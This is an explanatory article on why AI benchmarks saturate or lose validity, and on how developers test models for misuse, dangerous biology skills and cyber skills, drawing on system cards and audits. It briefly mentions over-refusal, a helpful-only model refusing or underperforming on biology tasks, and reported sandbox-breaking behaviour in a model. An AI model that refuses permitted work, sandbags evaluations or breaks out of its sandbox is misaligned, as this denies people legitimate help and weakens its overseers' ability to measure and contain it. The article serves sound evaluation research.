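# Why AI benchmarks saturate and miss real-world misuse, and how to test specific threat scenarios

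## Benchmarks, safety tests and misuse: what they are and what they decide

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and respond to written prompts in writing. They can now also search the web, run code and work through long tasks on a computer. Researchers first used benchmarks to measure progress, but developers now also rely on them, alongside other tests, to decide whether a model is safe to release.

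An eval, short for evaluation, is any test of an AI system, including benchmarks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the company uses eval results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should address. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Developers run many evals. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described a round in October 2024 in which one Anthropic team ran thousands, and a staff member launched a thousand copies of a model instructed to break into simulated targets.

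Much of this testing concerns misuse, which means a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), from the US standards institute, describe the risk in nearly the same words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 30 countries helped to steer, calls it malicious use and distinguishes it from malfunction, where a system fails without anyone intending it to. For example, a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine may cause harm, but nobody has misused it. Testing for that failure requires quite different prompts from testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud.

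A threat scenario specifies who wants to do what harm, with what resources, by which steps, and where a model would help. "Someone might use a chatbot for fraud" is too vague to test. A lone swindler who speaks no Dutch, has a few hundred euros, and needs letters in the voice of an Amsterdam landlord is a threat scenario, or at least the start of one. From that description, a tester can work out what to type and what sort of answer would help the swindler.

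### From one test item to a release decision

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, offers a convenient item to follow: name the capital of Laos, given the options London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A program sends the question and the options to the model as a prompt. The model responds with a letter. A second program, the grader, compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Anthropic, in an engineering post, reduces every eval to this skeleton of an input and some grading logic applied to the output. The program repeats the exchange for all N items, and the benchmark score is the mean of the grades:

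score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

If a model gets 430 of 500 items right, it scores 86%.

Most tests are more complicated than that. An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so a human expert or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's responses) grades it against written criteria. An agent test gives the model tools and a working environment, lets it act over many steps, and then grades what it has done. The grade can also record something other than correctness. In a refusal test, each item is a request, and the grader records whether the model declined it. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that the model declines.

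Even a simple benchmark's score depends on testing choices that the score doesn't show. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) looked at MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 tasks from mathematics to law. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Some laboratories also showed the model worked examples first, or had it reason step by step, and both are known to raise scores. Two companies could therefore report different results on nominally the same test without either making an error.

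The scores then go into a system card, the long document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics including coding and research skills, tests of safeguards, honesty and user wellbeing. People at the company compare the results with its written policy and decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with extra protections. The scores alone can't settle that decision, because someone still has to argue that "86% on this set of items" means "safe enough for the public". Most of the problems with safety testing are in that argument.

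Evaluators rely heavily on automated benchmarks partly because these tests are easy to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

### Four questions that a test can answer

"The model passed its safety tests" can mean at least four different things. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher offers readers a chatbot for discussing a new detective novel and wants it to keep the murderer's name secret.

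**Capability tests** check whether a model can do something. The publisher, for example, quizzes the model on the plot. If the model has never seen the last chapter and cannot work out the culprit, the secret is safe. A low score is therefore reassuring, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, because people would rather the model lacked this ability. But a low score offers little reassurance unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and it is difficult. Anthropic learned this from an outside audit of its models by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach during the audit.

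**Compliance** tests measure whether the model will help a person who asks. The testers type "who did it?" in fifty wordings and count the refusals. A high refusal rate is reassuring up to a point, but a chatbot that declined every question about the book would score 100% and be useless to readers. Declining a legitimate request, such as one for the name of the detective, is called over-refusal, and its rate should be low. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises measuring both rates, since either can look excellent while the other is very poor.

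**Robustness** is how well a model's safeguards hold under attack. A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, or account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Robustness can be tested by red teaming, a systematic search for weaknesses by people who play the attacker. The publisher might pay ten puzzle enthusiasts to spend a week trying to get the name out of the chatbot, and record how many succeed and how many hours they take. Few successes, each after many hours, would suggest that the safeguards are robust.

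The term "red teaming" is not used consistently, though. In 2023 Anthropic also used it for sessions in which national security experts probed whether a model could make a predefined threat worse, which is closer to a test of capability. A report that a red team found nothing therefore means little unless the reader knows what the team was looking for. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, treats refusal testing as an automated form of red teaming. This groups direct requests with sustained attempts to get around a refusal, although a model can handle one well and the other badly.

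**Uplift** is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means. To run an uplift study, the publisher removes the last chapter, gives the book to two groups of readers, lets both search the web, and gives only one group the chatbot. If 45% of the readers with the chatbot name the murderer and 30% of the others do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A figure near zero is reassuring if the groups are large enough for a real difference to show.

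Red teaming seldom supplies this comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could do anything with it, and that reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search. In the publisher's case, if every fan site prints the murderer's name, a chatbot that reveals it fails on compliance but gives readers almost no uplift. A chatbot might also pass on compliance by never stating the name, yet discuss the clues so helpfully that most readers work it out themselves.

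### How thresholds turn scores into decisions

Developers use documents called safety frameworks to set out in advance how they intend to respond to dangerous test results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks center on thresholds, which are limits that trigger a specific action when a model passes them. Under Anthropic's October 2024 framework, for example, Mint reported that if a model came close, in evals, to giving significantly helpful advice for building a biological or chemical weapon, the company would delay its release until fixes were in place to contain the risk.

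In practice, applying that rule has taken a good deal of judgement, not just looking up a number, and newer versions of the frameworks reflect this. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, and it asked instead for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to those for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

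In late 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold. In one exercise, teams worked with the model on demanding scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. An earlier critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made the same charge against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, saying that they publish results that often look strong but usually leave out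 why those results indicate safety.

The complaint seems fair, though a fixed trigger score would also be problematic because a change of formatting can shift scores so much. Companies also have reasons to weigh other evidence besides scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which deals with whether models behave as intended rather than with misuse, describes combining test results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. Outsiders must then trust the people weighing the evidence, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still happens inside the firms that build the models. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like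 access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

For several years, decisions to release a model on the basis of its test scores rested mostly on the argument that nobody can use a model to do something dangerous if the model cannot do it. A model that fails a biology quiz, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* credits Lawrence Chan of METR with the observation that laboratories relied on this argument implicitly. The argument no longer applies once models start to pass the quiz.

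### Lost resolution and invalidity

A benchmark saturates when the best models score near its observed ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them reliably. Its questions may still be sound, and it may still distinguish between weaker models.

An invalid test, by contrast, measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure, and a lack of it can be hard to notice. In 2023 Anthropic described running BBQ, a test of social bias that scores models from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of its models scored 0, and the team felt optimistic. Then one of the test's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so the scores were technically unbiased but useless as evidence about the models' bias.

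Validity depends on the claim a test is used to support as well as on the test itself. Batalis points out that picking a correct answer, such as Vientiane, from a list is different evidence from recalling it unprompted. Likewise, spotting errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols doesn't show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The planted-error test may be a sound measure of error-spotting, but it is invalid as a measure of practical help at the bench.

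Either fault can occur without the other. A test that has models write out the world's capitals unprompted is a valid measure of that knowledge, but it would be saturated if every leading model got them all right. Scores on the planted-error test might range from 30% to 80%, well short of saturation, and still reveal little about who could rescue an experiment. Some tests have both faults. For example, every leading model might refuse all of a hundred requests for help with crime that are worded more crudely than any competent criminal would word them. The results could not be used to rank the models, and they would reveal almost nothing about how the models respond to a patient user who lies about his purpose. Harder items would restore the ranking, but they would not make the test any better at predicting what that user gets.

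## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

On Math-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% and Claude Opus 4, in fifth place, scored 98.2%, a difference of five problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of saturation, because the top scores are near the observed ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. Saturation in this sense doesn't depend on whether the models beat people. Researchers often lack good human baselines, and two models can both outscore people while remaining far enough apart to rank.

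Top scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The models may share a weakness, the test may be too noisy, or faulty items may hold every score down. On LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, the top five models were within 1.09 points of one another at around 79%. Stagnation can even occur on a scale with no ceiling, such as the ratings on Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists late-November Arena ratings in which only six points separate fifth place from tenth, while each rating has a margin of error of three to eight points.

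Scores on a stagnated benchmark may spread out again if someone finds a new way to train models or repairs the broken items. There is almost no room for this on a saturated benchmark, where scores are already near the maximum.

### A number for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that compares first place with fifth. The calculation begins with the standard error of each score, which estimates how much the score would typically move if the testers swapped the items for others of the same kind:

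SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

Here s is the score as a fraction and n_eff is the effective number of items. Normally that would just be n, the number of items in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead, so a test of 400 items counts as if it had 20. They then combine the errors of the two models and divide the gap between the scores by the result:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

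R is the gap in units of noise. When R is 3, the gap is three times as large as the standard error, and luck is an unlikely explanation. When R is 0.3, luck could easily have produced it. The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

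They used √n because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With plain n, the largest benchmarks would almost automatically have had tiny standard errors and very low saturation. Still, √n is a large adjustment to make without measuring how noisy each test is.

The saturation score S can change greatly with n_eff, the effective number of test items, even when the models' answers stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95%, and the fifth-best scores 90%. With n_eff = 20, the combined standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.09)/20), or about 0.083. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by this error gives an R of about 0.60 and an S of about 0.70, on the border between moderate and high saturation. If all 400 items are counted, the combined standard error drops to about 0.019, R rises to about 2.7, and S falls below 0.001, which is very low saturation.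 If n_eff is 1, so that test size makes no difference, S is 0.98, which is very high.

The best model here got 380 of the 400 items right and the fifth got 360, a gap of 5 points. An ordinary significance test at 95% confidence requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, and this one passes easily when all 400 items are counted. The index instead uses n_eff = √400 = 20, which raises the required gap to around 16 points and makes the benchmark look much more saturated than a conventional test would. Some extra caution is reasonable, because the standard error formula covers only luck in the choice of items and leaves out, for instance, the formatting effects that Anthropic found on MMLU. But √n doesn't measure that noise either, and it shrinks large tests the most, counting 10,000 items as 100.

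Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on these choices. Replacing √n with n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) in the same bin. Ignoring test size left 23.3%, and comparing first place with third instead of fifth left 48.3%. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and most benchmarks that changed bins moved only to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated.

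Five of their case studies show where this matters. The last column recalculates R from their figures with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | S | R with √n | R with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
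| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

LiveBench and Math-500 stay below 1.96 whether n or √n is used, so their top models are hard to separate. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, falls in the high bin, but its first and fifth models differ by 2.9 standard errors when every item is counted. Even the 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, would fail the 1.96 test with √n.

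The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it takes the highest score so far as the ceiling. The best model is always at that ceiling, whether it scored 99% or 30%. A high S can therefore mean saturation or stagnation, and only the scores themselves show which.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, many of which developers regularly include in their reports on new models. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with an S of at least 0.9. Counting every item would lower every S, so 29 is a high estimate.

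Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. When the team put all the benchmarks' properties into one statistical model, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because more items reduce the standard error, which raises R and lowers S.

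Several features that people might expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks that required written answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or similar formats. Items generated from a template, such as "What is the capital of …?", did no worse than items with more varied wording. Keeping the test data private didn't help either, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The paper's conclusion that public test data makes no difference therefore has little support. LiveBench's top scores were close together despite regular updates.

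Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to age, since the multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average. Age also complicates their finding that benchmarks written by experts are less saturated at comparable ages. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the age differences between the groups were large enough (p = 0.0017) to make a clean comparison difficult. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful, since the annotators classed Math-500 as written by experts.

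### Why the top scores converge

Leaderboards show that scores have converged but not why. Several causes can produce the same pattern, often at once.

The simplest reason a benchmark stops telling models apart is that models improve while the test stays the same. Suppose one model gets 2% of a certain kind of question wrong and another gets 1% wrong. On a 400-item test, they would be expected to make eight and four mistakes, a difference that luck could explain. Testers would need more than 1,100 items to be confident that a one-point gap is real. Differences between models get harder to detect as scores approach 100%, even if they still matter to someone who asks a million questions.

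Harder questions would help, but they have become difficult to write. In "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", a May 2026 newsletter listed in *AI in math* by the research organisation Epoch AI, Greg Burnham advises test writers to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the models.

Developers also optimise for well-known tests by trying many versions of a model and keeping the prompts, settings and training data that score best. Practice with a fixed format raises scores even if nobody has seen the answers. Akhtar and colleagues cite work by Chandak and others on multiple-choice tests where models could learn to pick the right option without reading the question. When every developer practises for the same test, their models tend to get similar scores. Akhtar and colleagues think this explains the link between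 a benchmark's age and its saturation, though they acknowledge that their data cannot identify the mechanism.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants, in a model's training data. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in August 2024, and developers soon routinely reported results on it with new models. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The test was especially exposed to contamination because the bug reports and original fixes are all public, and developers train models on public code.

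OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for 15 turns. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all of them could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. But if all the leading developers train on the same public code, their models will tend to gain points on the same items, which raises their scores and brings them closer together.

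One way to check for contamination is to keep part of a test from the model's developer. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to many of the problems, but Epoch holds back the rest. Tier 4, the hardest part, originally had 48 private problems, and OpenAI had 28 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

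A 30-point difference can be luck only on a test with very few items. Each problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 was worth about two points. When GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, it led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* noted that this lead was not significant. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. A small test can fail to separate the leading models long before any of them nears a perfect score. A larger set would be expensive, since a professional mathematician must write each problem and others must check it.

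### When the items are faulty

Some benchmark items have a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct answers. In 2024, OpenAI tried to keep such items out of SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and it kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

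At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a specific detail that wasn't in the task description. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

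These percentages apply to the hard tasks only. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16.4%. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly and every other task was sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test.

Contamination can raise a model's score above that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model identified the parameter from the software's later release history. A good programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of 12 Python projects rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and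 recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from later in 2026, describes a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

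Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro lower scores, because overly strict tests reject good solutions and vague or misleading instructions lead models astray. Other faults raise scores. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is equivalent to about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of faulty tasks, only 531 were free of serious faults. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 faulty tasks. It may have passed some of them by correctly guessing what the tests required, but the score doesn't show whether it did.

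OpenAI has an interest in these benchmarks because its own models are ranked on them, but the examples of faults in SWE-bench Verified are public, so anyone can check them. The faults also matter beyond the rankings, because OpenAI uses results like these in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. It acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

### How quickly FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 filled up

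FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 2% for Grok 4 in July 2025, in a run where technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new model.

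Epoch did not test all the models under the same conditions. It ran GPT-5 Pro by hand through a web app that could search the internet, whereas its standard set-up gave models only a tool for running code. Models kept reaching the limit on how much text they could read and write while working on a problem, so Epoch increased the limit tenfold in November 2025. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two problems and adjusted the scores.

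FrontierMath later needed much bigger repairs. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

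Some of the rise from 38% to 98% came from the repairs, but they can't explain all of it. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems. Even if none of those were among the 7 removed, and it would also have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. If OpenAI used the same 41 problems, Astra's 98% means that it missed one.

One model scoring 98% doesn't yet meet the definition of saturation, which requires several top models with scores too close to separate. The test can still distinguish Astra from weaker models, but it can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

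ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness was holding the model back. With OpenAI's alternative, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, the score tripled.

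When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize, which makes the games, tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Press reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that these figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that it had printed the comparison itself. The rise with the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

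ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where the highest effort didn't give the highest score. The Standard scores are much more useful for choosing an effort level, because the Provider Adapter scores barely differ. The same games can therefore be saturated with one harness and still leave plenty of room for improvement with another.

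Test writers can leave more room for scores to rise by choosing harder tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. But a test this hard also fails to separate models when they all score close to zero.

### When saturation is good news

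Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. If a test is valid and covers its subject well, and the leading models all score near the maximum, they can probably do the task. A company that needs only that task done can stop comparing scores and choose the cheapest of them.

It is hard to tell whether the models have mastered the task or only the test. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, there is some evidence of mastery besides the score. The games are designed to be unfamiliar, and with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still limits the claim to games like these, with fixed rules and definite endings, and does not think Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The evidence is weaker for Math-500, in which Akhtar and colleagues' annotators recorded contamination. A score of 99% may therefore reflect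 both mathematical skill and memory, and only new problems of the same difficulty would show how much each contributed.

A score near the ceiling on a test of dangerous skills, in areas such as biology and hacking, is unwelcome even when the test is sound.

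## When tests for dangerous skills can no longer rule danger out

Developers had long treated low scores on these tests as a sign of safety. Their reasoning, which might be called the argument from inability, has three steps:

1. To help someone past a particular obstacle to causing harm, a model must be able to do a certain task.
2. The model fails the task, even when testers try hard to make it succeed.
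3. Therefore the model can't help anyone past that obstacle.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is hard to establish because testers have to know which obstacles actually stop people. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities matter to them, partly because access to information is restricted. Testers may also pick a task that an attacker could skip. For example, a model that can't recall a fact about a virus may still find it with a search tool.

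The second premise depends on elicitation. On one automated test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with Anthropic's standard one. Refusals can also hide what a model can do, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same zero as one that can't. Anthropic therefore runs many of these tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although Anthropic doesn't believe this affected its conclusions much.

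The number of attempts matters as well, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten looks weak if testers give it a single attempt. With 30 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why passing proves less than failing

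The argument doesn't work in reverse. Suppose someone baking a wedding cake for 300 guests phones a friend for help. A friend who doesn't know what goes into a cake is no use. But even if the friend knows every recipe, the cake may fail, because the baker also needs a big enough oven, a feel for when the batter is right, and several reliable helpers.

Weapons involve similar obstacles. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists tacit laboratory knowledge (skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down), operational constraints and bottlenecks in acquisition. It says their effect on real-world risk is still hard to quantify. A model could answer every question on a quiz correctly without removing any of these obstacles.

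A test stops being useful evidence once nearly every model passes it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10% of new models could really help with some harm, and 98% of those would pass a certain quiz. While models are generally weak, only 20% of the harmless ones pass. Failing the quiz then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.3%, and passing raises it to 35%. Later, when models know much more, 95% of the harmless ones pass too. If the share of dangerous models is still 10%, a pass now raises the probability only to 10.3%. A fail would still be somewhat reassuring, but hardly any model fails.

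### Biology and chemistry tests

The early tests were mostly quizzes. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a high score may reflect good general knowledge of science. LAB-Bench, from the same year, covers practical biology work, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences.

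In early 2025, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it considered its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling danger out. By September 2026, Anthropic's list of tests for judging chemical and biological risk included neither WMDP nor LAB-Bench.

The list still included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, many with images, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Experts who took it scored 22.1% on average, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The test isn't saturated in the usual sense, because 58% leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it stopped being reassuring when models outscored the experts.

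The card for Mythos 5.1 gives, for each automated test on known biological weapons, the score that Anthropic would find notable or concerning:

| Test | Mark set in advance | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.58 |
| DNA synthesis screening | all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

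The last test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks that synthesis companies run on orders. The model fell far short, but Anthropic doesn't trust the grading and plans to drop the test. The grading may reject some designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, so a low score can't rule out that a model has this skill.

Small differences on these tests also mean little. On the older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test software, Mythos 5 led 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider these shifts meaningful.

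None of the automated tests covers chemical weapons, for which Anthropic relies on experts working with the model. Two chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Expert judgement can cover much more than a quiz, but a panel this small and divided can't rule much out either.

### Cyber tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench collects 40 of these challenges from four competitions. Anthropic used only 35 of them because of limits in its own infrastructure. In February 2026, it reported that Opus 4.6 scored about 100%, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all 10 attempts.

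The two results could hide a big difference in reliability. A model that solved each challenge only one time in ten would have come close to Opus 4.6's score, but it would almost never solve a challenge ten times in a row. So Cybench might still have had some room to measure improvement in February if Anthropic had counted single attempts, but by April it had none. Anthropic also found that its grader had been marking some successful solutions as wrong, an error that makes models look safer than they are.

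Anthropic had already concluded in February that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber skills, so it turned to harder tests based on real software. In one, the model receives 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working attack, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, though almost every success relied on the same two bugs. It still outperformed the earlier models when testers removed those bugs.

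The replacement tests are saturating too. ExploitBench, one of the four cyber capability tests in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, was essentially saturated by November, according to thezvi. On another, ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, but some of the tasks have no solution, so the highest possible score is below 100%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model also rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, versus 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

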